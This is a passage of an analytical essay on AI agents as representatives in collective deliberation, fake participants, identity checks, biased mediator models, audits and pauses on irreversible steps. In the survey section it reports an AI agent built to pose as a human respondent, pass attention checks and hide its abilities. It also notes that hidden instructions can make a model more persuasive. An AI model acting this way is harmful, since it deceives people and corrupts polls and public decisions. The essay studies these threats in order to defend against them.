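A parallel run of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's models, shows the size of these effects:

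| Comparison | Gain in similarity to the person's preferred budget |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group, instead of none | 6.2 points |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most | About 3.1 points |
| Stating preferred numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 points |

If the last four effects are additive, they total about 11 points. How an agent argues could then matter more than whether a person has an agent. Anyone who learned this would have a reason to tell their agent to be long-winded and stubborn.

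An agent's influence also depended on its model. In the main experiment, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. People who could afford a better agent would therefore have more say. To reduce this advantage, organisers could give everyone the same model, limit the length of messages and vary the speaking order. But a single model would apply the same default to everyone, and this kind of bias distorts the total most.

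### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire, but when participants compared the three methods side by side, agents closed a little under 60 per cent of the gap. Most people still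 preferred to take part directly.

However, "taking part" meant talking to four AI agents, with no other humans present. One participant found it hard to keep up with them. When the researchers asked people to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study, opinion split evenly. The experiment therefore shows that having an agent speak for you is a fairly popular alternative to debating with AI agents yourself. Comparing it with ordinary deliberation would require a group of real people talking to each other.

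Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but these judgements explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly. People seem to value speaking for themselves even when an agent would represent their views accurately. People whose agents argued less cooperatively were also more inclined to prefer having an agent, so many users might choose less cooperative settings without intending to manipulate anyone.

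### Agents for lawmakers

Politicians leave years of speeches and votes from which to build an agent, while an ordinary person might give it a few minutes of conversation. Gudiño-Rosero used Swiss parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023 to build agents for 138 lawmakers in six parties. Each party's agents then discussed legislation that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. In each of five rounds, a mediator model drafted a party statement and the agents criticised it.

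Gudiño-Rosero compared these statements with the parties' official press releases by counting how many of a party's factions each text represented well. By the agents' own ratings, the generated statement clearly did better in 47 of 62 cases. As a check, a model rated the texts using what the same lawmakers had said in parliament about each project. By those ratings, the generated statement did better in 29 of 42 cases.

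| Party | Correlation between agents' and speech-based ratings | Generated statement better, by agents' ratings | Generated statement better, by speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0.68 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 0.54 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Liberals | 0.43 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| The Centre | 0.25 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 0.22 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |

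The correlations, calculated from both kinds of press-release rating, show how closely an agent's judgement follows what its lawmaker said. They are very weak for the Centre and the People's Party, despite up to twenty years of records. The agents' task was also easier because they had their lawmakers' votes and only had to supply the reasons. Agents can apparently help describe a party's range of views while representing some of its members poorly. Outperforming a press release is also a weak test, since parties write press releases partly to look united.

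### How to tell whether an agent is faithful

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a good representative as an agent that leads the group to an outcome as good for the participants as if the person it represents had taken part. This should hold under every decision procedure the group might use, but the agent doesn't have to use the words the person would have used.

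Jarrett and colleagues tested this with records from the Habermas Machine experiments. They replaced one member's or the whole group's criticisms of the draft statement with criticisms written by agents, then had the system revise the draft again. When the agents were trained on other people's criticisms, the new statements scored about as well as the originals. But a model estimated those scores, and the agents didn't have to write the opinions. The researchers also intended the agents for simulations, not as substitutes for people.

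One example shows what the definition can miss. A participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained agent kept this warning, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the issue well.

The definition also becomes too easy to satisfy as groups grow. In a deliberation among 8 billion people, replacing one person's agent with a random stranger's would almost never change the outcome, so nearly any agent would count as faithful. Replacing every agent at once is a better test of the system, but errors in opposite directions could still cancel out.

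A stronger test would use people who are about to deliberate anyway. Beforehand, each person's agent would write an opinion and answer specific questions on its owner's behalf. Organisers would then show each person five opinions, one by their own agent and four by agents of people on the same side, and ask which one their agent wrote. Random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. If people recognised their own agent's opinion only 25 per cent of the time, the agents' opinions would reflect little more than which side their owners were on.

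The specific questions would give a more exact measure. People don't always give the same answer twice, so organisers should ask them again a week later to see how consistent they are. They should also test a basic agent that knows only a person's age, sex, country and general position. Suppose people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers, the basic agent gets 70 per cent right, and the personal agent gets 77. The personal agent has then closed 7 of the 10 points between the basic agent and people's own consistency, or 70 per cent of the gap. Organisers should report this figure separately for each language and level of education, and for questions where the person disagrees with the model's default, because that is where a person most needs a representative.

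Finally, the people would deliberate with one another while their agents held a parallel discussion using the same information. Organisers would then compare each person's final views with their agent's. An agent that passed the first tests but failed this one could report what its owner thinks now, but it couldn't deliberate for them.

### Delegating and taking part

For most decisions, a person without an agent would have no say. Low and Duys want agents for these cases, not to replace people who already take part. Chen and colleagues' model partly supports this view. In the model, decisions made through agents never fit people's preferences better overall than decisions people make directly, but people can still be better off with agents once the effort of taking part is counted. An agent could also bring a rare argument to thousands of groups that its owner would never have time to visit.

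Enríquez and colleagues object that people must take part in deliberation themselves for it to change their preferences, increase their empathy and make them justify their views to one another. Schneier and Sanders add that people form political preferences through discussion, so an agent can't simply discover them beforehand. They also argue that people who let agents argue for them may lose the ability to argue themselves. Tang makes the same point by comparing the use of such agents to sending a digital double to the gym.

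The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is only weak evidence against this objection. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them, nearly as much as the 15.4 points when they took part themselves. But they rated the process three times as it went on, so they were probably following it, unlike a typical Habermolt user. The experiment also had no comparison group that only answered the question twice, so some of the movement may have been random.

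Delegation poses a dilemma for the long reflection in particular. If an agent holds firmly to what its owner said, it can't be persuaded, so it isn't deliberating. If it changes its position, it speaks for someone whom nobody has persuaded. The agent might correctly predict that its owner would have been convinced, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but the owner would still disagree with the conclusion and have no reason of their own to accept it.

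Agents are therefore more useful for bringing arguments to their owners than for making decisions on their behalf. An agent could follow a thousand discussions, state its owner's known views where they are relevant, and report the two or three arguments most likely to change the owner's mind. The owner would spend a few minutes a week reading these arguments and replying with a decision, and the agent would use each reply to correct its memory of the owner's views.

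For small, reversible decisions, letting agents vote may be better than leaving people out. On an irreversible question, an agent's vote shouldn't count until its owner has heard the main arguments and confirmed it. This rule would be hard to keep because agents are faster and cheaper than people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also describes agents that take part in lawmaking for their users as promising, and predicts that the law will become a key means of keeping people involved in important decisions despite competitive pressure to replace them.

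## Preventing fraud, manipulation and capture

Software that can represent absent people can also be used to invent participants. In a fake-participant attack, or Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. Suppose a million people vote on a proposal and split evenly. An attacker who adds 50,000 fake votes in favour raises support to 550,000 out of 1,050,000, or 52.4 per cent.

Bridging can give the same fakes much more power. Polis scores a statement by multiplying together its levels of agreement in each group, so one hostile group can bring its score close to zero. If the fakes always vote alike, the software may put them in a group of their own, which would give fewer than 5 per cent of the accounts a veto. A statement with 90 per cent support in each of two real groups would score 0.81 without the fakes. If they all reject it, the score falls to about 0.00002 (0.81 × 1/50,002).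 A statement with only 30 per cent support in each real group would rank far higher, at 0.09, if the fakes backed it.

Organisers could ignore very small groups in case they are fake, but real minorities would then lose their protection too. Organisers can't tell from the votes alone whether a small group is real, so any rule that protects small groups depends on a separate check that their members exist.

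### Fake comments in public consultations

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each.

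The companies it hired were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up comments and signed them with real people's names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators couldn't identify.

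Most of these fakes were crude. In 2018, Ryan Singel of Stanford removed form letters and duplicates and estimated that 99.7 per cent of the remaining comments, about 800,000 in all, opposed the repeal. That filter would work less well today, because a language model can word every fake differently.

Britain's health department faced a similar attack in its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. It classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of these responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have made 81.3 per cent of respondents appear to disagree with restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Without them, 79.6 per cent agreed, according to the UK Government's *Creating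 a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*.

These bots were easy to catch because they ticked boxes but wrote nothing. The department said that such responses often came in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses. Its classification was probably right, but it refused to release the data that researchers needed to check it. Officials who can delete fake responses could also delete their opponents' responses, so somebody independent needs to see the evidence.

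Fake comments are harder to spot when they are mixed with real ones. In June 2025 an air-quality board in Southern California voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on gas appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three knew nothing about any comment. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Replies from 400 randomly chosen senders would have given a margin of error of about five percentage points. The board had also received a legal threat from a federal prosecutor, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

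### Machines that pass as survey respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person. Each copy had an age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers. It paused as if reading and made typing errors. It failed only ten of 6,000 attempts at attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It also hid its abilities by declining, 97.7 per cent of the time, tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

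Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 such agents to a poll would have changed which candidate was ahead.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a single survey is much easier than lasting on a managed panel, where the company tracks each account's devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also point out that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can repeat the test. One author works for Prolific, the company that recruits participants for the Global Dialogues.

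A study funded by Prolific found little sign of such agents. Fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The figure was 16 per cent on a thirteenth service, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial, but a trial of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. Most of the trial surveys came from ordinary commercial chatbots, and outside researchers can't test the detector on agents designed to evade it.

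So the attack is possible but was apparently still rare on the better panels. This is only mildly reassuring, because faking a worldwide deliberation could influence the future of humanity, which is a much stronger motive than the few dollars someone earns by faking a paid survey.

Detecting fake participants by their answers will probably keep getting harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection, but an attacker can instruct an agent to avoid each one. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents that operate a web browser often disclosed that they were AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but an attacker would instruct them to do neither.

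Real people also use language models to write their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Organisers should still count the votes of people who use models, but the reasons they give may come from the model. Asking them to explain their answers aloud would help show which reasons are their own.

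### Three ways to check that someone is real

The alternative is to check people before they take part. "The technology exists to verify real human participation," Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Ideally, the check would prove personhood without revealing anyone's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) call a digital pass that does this a personhood credential. It could be based on a government identity system, a body scan by a private organisation, or the word of people who know the applicant.

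| Method and example | Coverage | Privacy cost | People it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity: India's Aadhaar | About 1.4 billion numbers issued | The state holds fingerprints, iris scans and photographs | People without papers, and those afraid of their government |
| Private body scan: World ID | About 17.5 million people in late 2025 | People must trust a company with a scan of their eyes | People who live far from a scanner or whose eyes it can't read |
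| Vouching: Proof of Humanity | About 17,000 people in 2022 | A public video of each member, and a record of who vouched for them | People who know no members |

Aadhaar shows that a poor country can enrol over a billion people, but the World Bank estimates that about 800 million people worldwide have no official identity document. Enrolled people can also have trouble using the system. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) studied a trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand that required fingerprint checks for subsidised food. People who hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the trial received 10 per cent less food on average.

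A government could also issue credentials to citizens it had invented. Organisers could limit each country's weight to its share of the world's population, which would remove most of the gain from inventing people. This limit wouldn't stop officials from using the credentials of real citizens who never take part.

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. People look into a metal sphere that photographs their irises, and software turns the pattern into a code and compares it with earlier codes. The company says it deletes the images by default. Regulators in Spain, Kenya and Brazil have nevertheless restricted the scheme, partly over whether people who are paid in cryptocurrency for a scan consent freely. World ID covers about one person in 450, far too few for a worldwide deliberation.

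A system that identifies people by body scans makes more mistakes as it enrolls more people, because it has to compare everyone with everyone else. India's 1.4 billion people make about a quintillion pairs. If one pair in a trillion matches by accident, the system will wrongly reject about a million people as already enrolled. The world's 8 billion people make about 32 times as many pairs, so the same error rate would exclude about 32 million people. A worldwide system would need local offices where those people could appeal.

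Vouching systems can verify people without a scan. In Proof of Humanity, an applicant posts a video and a deposit, and an existing member confirms that they are real. Anyone can challenge the application and win the deposit if it turns out to be fake. Other systems analyse the network of acquaintances. Suppose an attacker creates 50,000 accounts that all vouch for one another, but only 20 real people have vouched for any of them. Software could limit the fakes to 200 by admitting, say, ten accounts for each of those links. But a remote village, whose members mostly know one another, forms the same pattern.

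No method of proving identity works for everyone, so a worldwide process would have to accept several. One person could then register three times, using an Aadhaar number, an iris code and friends who vouch for them. Organisers could draw a random sample of accounts and ask their owners to appear at a local office on the same day. The number who didn't appear would give a rough estimate of the duplicates and fakes in the sample, although some real people would miss the appointment too.

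### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

A credential would be dangerous in an autocracy if it linked people's opinions to their names. Cryptography can keep the two apart:

1. A woman's phone generates a long secret number. It puts the number through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and sends only the resulting code to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds her code to a public list.
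3. When she joins a deliberation, her phone combines the secret number with the deliberation's title and applies the one-way function again. The result is her ticket.
4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the ticket and one of the codes on the list come from the same secret number, without showing which code.
5. The platform checks the proof and refuses any ticket it has already accepted.

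If she tries to join twice, her phone produces the same ticket and the platform rejects the second attempt. Another deliberation has a different title, so her phone produces a different ticket for it, and nobody can link the two tickets. World ID uses this kind of method.

The issuer still knows that she enrolled, and the platform may recognise her by her internet address or what she writes. Her votes could also identify her if organisers publish them. Thirty votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass" can form about 200 trillion patterns, so a neighbour who knew a dozen of her votes might be able to find the rest.

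People can also sell their credentials. In 2023 TechCrunch reported that traders in China were offering World ID accounts that people in other countries had verified, for $30 or less. Even so, having to buy accounts makes a large attack much more expensive. At $30 each, the broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments on net neutrality would have cost $255 million. To move an evenly split vote of 8 billion people to 52 per cent, an attacker would have to add about 333 million accounts, at a cost of $10 billion. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not a large government that believed the whole future was at stake.

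Westwood thinks polls that draw people at random from phone numbers or addresses are probably immune to fake accounts, because an attacker can't volunteer. But small samples are cheap to corrupt with bribes. Two hundred bribes would move an evenly split assembly of 10,000 to 52 per cent. The Global Citizens' Assembly had 105 members and required 85 per cent support, so 16 bribes could have blocked any proposal. A secret ballot is the best protection, because the briber can't check how anyone voted.

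### Control of the questions

Even if every participant is real, whoever sets the questions can influence the result. In 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the British monarch with a president appointed by parliament. Polls suggested that most people wanted a republic, but many of them wanted to elect the president directly, which the ballot didn't offer. The proposal lost by 55 per cent to 45.

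The order of the questions can matter just as much. In the earlier example, most voters preferred parking to a garden, a garden to a playground, and a playground to parking. Suppose the building's manager holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. The manager can get any of the three results, without changing anyone's vote, by choosing which two options to put first. If the first vote is between parking and the garden, the playground wins in the end. If it is between the garden and the playground, parking wins, and if it is between the playground and parking, the garden wins.

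If people rank all the options at once, nobody controls the order of voting, but somebody still decides which options to include. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. A worldwide process could do the same with a council drawn by lot. It should also publish every question the council rejects, so that others can see what was left out.

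### Models that favour one side

A model that interviews people or summarises their views can change those views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models arguing for a position can move opinion, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, and about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained.

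Special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions alone made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. An operator could therefore make a model more persuasive by adding a few hidden lines to its instructions.

People would notice a mediator that argued this hard, but a slight push would be enough. If a model persuaded one participant in fifty to switch to the side it favored, an even split would become 52 to 48. That is the same effect as the 333 million fake accounts, and identity checks would not detect it because every participant would be real.

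Organisers could detect such a push by randomly assigning people to models from different companies, if enough people took part. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference between two models, they would need about 9,800 people on each, a number a worldwide process could easily reach. The test would not detect a bias that all the models share, such as the tendency to underrepresent minority views in summaries.

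### One owner for the whole platform

A company or state that ran the entire platform could let in fake participants, choose the questions and instruct the model, and it would also hold the records that might prove it had done so. In Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, opposition candidates led the count of paper ballots in several Moscow districts, but lost all of them to candidates backed by the authorities after officials added the online votes. The opposition called it fraud, and outsiders had no reliable way to check.

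Owners can also end outside scrutiny after allowing it. Academics relied on free access to Twitter's data for years, until the company withdrew it in 2023. Goldberg and colleagues note that governments and other political actors use digital platforms to track people, which can lead those people to censor themselves. A platform that records what everyone thinks about the future would be unusually useful for such tracking, even if no vote on it were ever altered.

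The best structural defence is to divide the work. One organisation could issue credentials, another host the discussion and several others supply models, so that no organisation could both identify people and rewrite what they said. Hosts in different countries could each keep a full copy of the contributions and calculate the result separately. This would be expensive. Goldberg and colleagues point out that some organisations can't afford to host even free software, and that data laws may prevent them from using a copy hosted abroad.

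### Checks that outsiders can make

Publishing code and data has worked well for Community Notes. Because X releases the ratings, outside researchers could discover the second divide that its algorithm ignores. But publishing only helps if people check what is published. The code for Polis is also open, but a bug that changed which statements participants saw lasted for 16 months. Published code also doesn't prove that the operator runs it, so outsiders need enough data to recalculate the results.

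Receipts can show whether the operator has deleted any contributions. The platform turns each contribution into a short code, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one remains, which it publishes. Changing any contribution would change the final code. With 8 billion contributions, a participant needs only 33 intermediate codes to check that theirs is included. If the operator deleted 1,000 contributions at random and 1 per cent of people checked, the chance that nobody would notice is about 1 in 23,000.

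Estonia lets people who vote online use a phone to check that their ballot arrived correctly, and about one in twenty does so. But a receipt could also prove to a briber how someone voted. Estonians can cancel a vote by voting again later, which makes bought votes unreliable. Receipts can't reveal fake contributions to a deliberation, or real ones that a model received but misread.

Participants can catch some misreadings by checking the system's summaries of their views. Habermolt has tried this, but few users revised an opinion, so organisers would do better to pay a random sample of people to check. But fake participants could still approve a false summary, and checking summaries doesn't help if a question was never asked.

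Independent auditors can look for problems that participants can't see, if they have enough access. New York's attorney general could obtain companies' internal documents, but published the findings more than three years after the Federal Communications Commission voted for repeal. The researchers who studied the British consultation received the bots' answers but not the technical data they needed to check them. For an irreversible decision, auditors should have full access from the start, and nobody should act on the result until the audit is finished.

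Auditors could also test the system while it runs. With the organisers' consent, they could secretly submit 100 statements expressing an unpopular view, follow them through the summaries, and remove them before the final count. If the system were dropping 5 per cent of such statements, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 100. A loss could result from censorship or an ordinary error, so the auditors would need to investigate the cause, which they could do by submitting popular statements in the same way and comparing the losses.

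## Getting governments and companies to wait and to act on the result

A worldwide deliberation needs governments and companies to commit to holding off irreversible steps while people deliberate, and to acting on what people conclude. Even a fully audited result will change nothing if someone has already taken the step it was about, or if the people in power ignore it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) treats securing these two commitments as separate problems, and the commitments do fail in different ways.

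Suppose the forty households agree not to pave the courtyard before they meet, and ask the manager to carry out whatever they decide. Any one household can break the agreement for everyone by pouring concrete. Carrying out the decision depends mainly on the manager, who could do only part of it, such as marking out the clear lane but fitting in six parking spaces instead of four. At world scale, waiting requires everyone capable of taking an irreversible step to hold back, including governments that never wanted the deliberation, but a single parliament can start acting on the result.

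### What a pause would have to prevent

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that a pause on irreversible change would have to cover far more than a few dramatic decisions. People's small, local choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. American cities came to depend on cars in roughly this way, through millions of separate choices about houses, roads and shops, and undoing that now would mean rebuilding whole suburbs.

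Preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Inspectors can guard against nuclear war by watching a limited number of reactors, enrichment plants and missile bases, but to stop a society from drifting they would have to watch what people build, buy and teach their children. Hanson thinks such a system would deserve to be called a "world government".

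Hanson also worries that if a pause succeeded, many people might come to see a static world as the ideal after generations of doing little but discussing values. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

Hanson's argument doesn't defeat Ord's version, in which ordinary life and most progress continue. It is a good objection to banning everything that is hard to reverse, but not to banning a short list of steps. One candidate is sending self-replicating probes to other galaxies, because fast enough probes would soon be impossible to recall. But everything not on the list would keep changing, including the values of the people deliberating, who might end up approving of changes that nobody chose.

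### Whether safety can come first

Stocker doubts that humanity can reach safety before it reflects. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is a question for the reflection. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence before they reflect, but so is how far humans should alter themselves. Stocker adds that a 10,000-year reflection would span about 500 generations, and that people might stay committed to it only if they could expect to live to see the end. Extending lives that far would also be a momentous choice made before the reflection.

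This objection is strongest against safety measures that nobody could undo. Countries can leave an arms-control treaty, so signing one settles much less about the future than creating a world government does. But such a treaty also protects people less, since a country may leave when it is most needed. Humanity would have to choose between accepting that risk and adopting safeguards that settle too much.

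### Why a rival might move first

Stocker's other objection is that a selfish group would break the pause if it gained more by being first to explore the galaxy than it lost by acting before the reflection was complete. Stocker compares this to the Allies' decision to build nuclear weapons so that the Axis powers would not have them first. The more likely it is that someone will break the pause, the less each of the others gains by waiting, and the more likely they are to break it too. Stocker concludes that everyone would know the pause had no chance of lasting, unless authoritarian institutions enforced it.

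*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes the current race to build AI more hopefully, as a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting the others to stay.

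Suppose there are ten actors. Waiting together is worth 10 to each of them, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and waiting while somebody else races is worth 0. An actor should wait if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that all nine others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 94.5 per cent sure of each one (0.945⁹ ≈ 0.6). Trust sustains itself above that level, but below it Stocker's spiral begins. So the pause needs a lot of trust, but it isn't certain to fail, as Stocker thinks it is.

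Trust is not enough if racing alone is worth more than waiting together, say 12 compared with 10. Each actor would then break the pause even if it were certain that the others would wait, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The others would have to make breaking the pause worse than waiting. If they could catch an offender early and leave it with only 4, they would need a better than 25 per cent chance of catching it, because at exactly 25 per cent, breaking the pause would be worth 12 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 10, the same as waiting.

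Whether governments and companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the others will, depends on what they think happens to the winner. Landemore and Tang think that a temporary lead in AI might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes that is not in a stag hunt, and would be swayed more by evidence that winning would be dangerous for the winner than by assurances about what rivals will do.

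### How small yearly risks add up

Suppose ten governments or companies could break the pause, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten keep to it for one year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. For ten years it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and for a hundred years 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004 per cent. For the pause to have an even chance of lasting the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined, each actor's risk of breaking it would have to be about 1 in 144,000 a year.

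The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also treats every actor and every year as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Pause lasts 10 years | Pause lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors, 1% a year each | 37% | 0.004% |
| Suspicion doubles each actor's risk to 2% | 13% | Practically 0 |
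| All ten would break the pause in the same crises, and only then | 90% | 37% |
| Each actor's risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability | 53% | 18% |
| The others stop nine out of ten attempts | 90% | 37% |
| Only two actors are capable of breaking the pause | 82% | 13% |

The fourth row has the same average risk as the first, but a century-long pause is more than 4,000 times as likely to succeed. Nobody knows in advance whether the world is stable, so that every actor's risk is low, or tense, so that every actor's risk is high. Using the average of the two risks understates the pause's chance of success because it ignores the possibility that every actor's risk is low. If the pause survived its first few decades, that would be evidence that the world was stable.

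The number of capable actors could also grow as technology gets cheaper. If it started at ten and doubled every decade, the chance of lasting thirty years would fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

### Making the pause easier to keep

A pause that covers only a few decisions needs less policing, and the Antarctic Treaty is an encouraging example. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. In 1959 twelve countries signed the treaty, which leaves the claims undecided, bans military activity and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. It has held for more than sixty years without a world government. But countries had little to gain from Antarctic territory, so few were tempted to break it.

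A pause on editing human embryos failed much sooner. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Less than three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. The list of postponed steps should therefore favour steps like launching ships to other stars, which only a few actors could take and others could see, over steps like editing embryos.

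The US has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two governments could therefore slow most of the largest AI projects, though not every smaller one.

A shorter pause would help even more. At the risks in the first row of the table, a one-year pause would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could finish the reflection in days, but points out that somebody would first have to build it. Humanity might set itself on a bad course in the meantime. A fast answer would also have to convince people, who can't read or discuss any faster than before.

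Verification would let each side see that the others were waiting. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

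Inspectors can also miss sites they have no right to visit. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were checking its declared sites. Inspectors of an AI pause would need access to undeclared data centres, including military ones, and governments would be reluctant to grant it.

Governments and companies would need less policing if most of them preferred the pause. Arel argues that most people stop wanting more once they have enough, and that advanced AI could provide enough for everyone. The pause could slow dangerous uses of AI and speed up medicine and education, so people would benefit while they waited.

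This argument depends on how much more a power would value all of space than a share of it. Suppose three powers could race for control of space, and each values the whole at 100 and believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning it. They can't all be right, but each would value racing at 60. If a third of space is already more than a power could use, each might value a guaranteed third at 90, and all three would rather divide space than race. But if the value to them is proportional to the amount of space, a third is worth only 33, and all three will race.

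Most people are probably like the first kind of power, but the leaders of governments and AI companies may not be. Arel notes as a hopeful sign that the heads of several AI companies signed a 2017 set of principles, including that humanity should plan for advanced AI with great care. This is weak evidence, because the same people later competed to build advanced AI.

### What happened to earlier recommendations

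Once people have deliberated, somebody with authority still has to act. Earlier consultations and assemblies have had very mixed results.

vTaiwan, an online consultation process, began after a minister asked the volunteer programmers of a group called g0v to help the public discuss new laws. A ministry normally had to agree to take part before a consultation opened. In 2015 participants used Polis to discuss Uber, the ride-hailing company. They found common ground on matters such as insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers, and in 2016 the government created rules for taxis that people book through apps.

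By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and supporters say about 80 per cent of them led to government action. That figure counts many kinds of action, and nobody knows how much the government would have done anyway. Officials were also free not to act on a proposal. A 2016 consultation produced recommendations for selling alcohol online, but years later Taiwan still banned such sales. vTaiwan relied heavily on volunteers and a few supportive officials, and its activity later declined.

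The Conference on the Future of Europe was much larger. It ran from May 2021 to May 2022 and had four panels of about 200 people each, drawn by lot from across the European Union, an online platform, and a plenary that included politicians. The conference made 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. The EU's three main institutions had promised to follow up, each within its own powers.

One proposal was to end most national vetoes in EU decisions, but every member state must ratify any change to the EU treaties. On the day the conference closed, 13 governments published a statement opposing any rushed attempt to change them. The European Parliament proposed treaty changes in November 2023, but two years later national leaders had still not voted on whether to call a convention to consider them.

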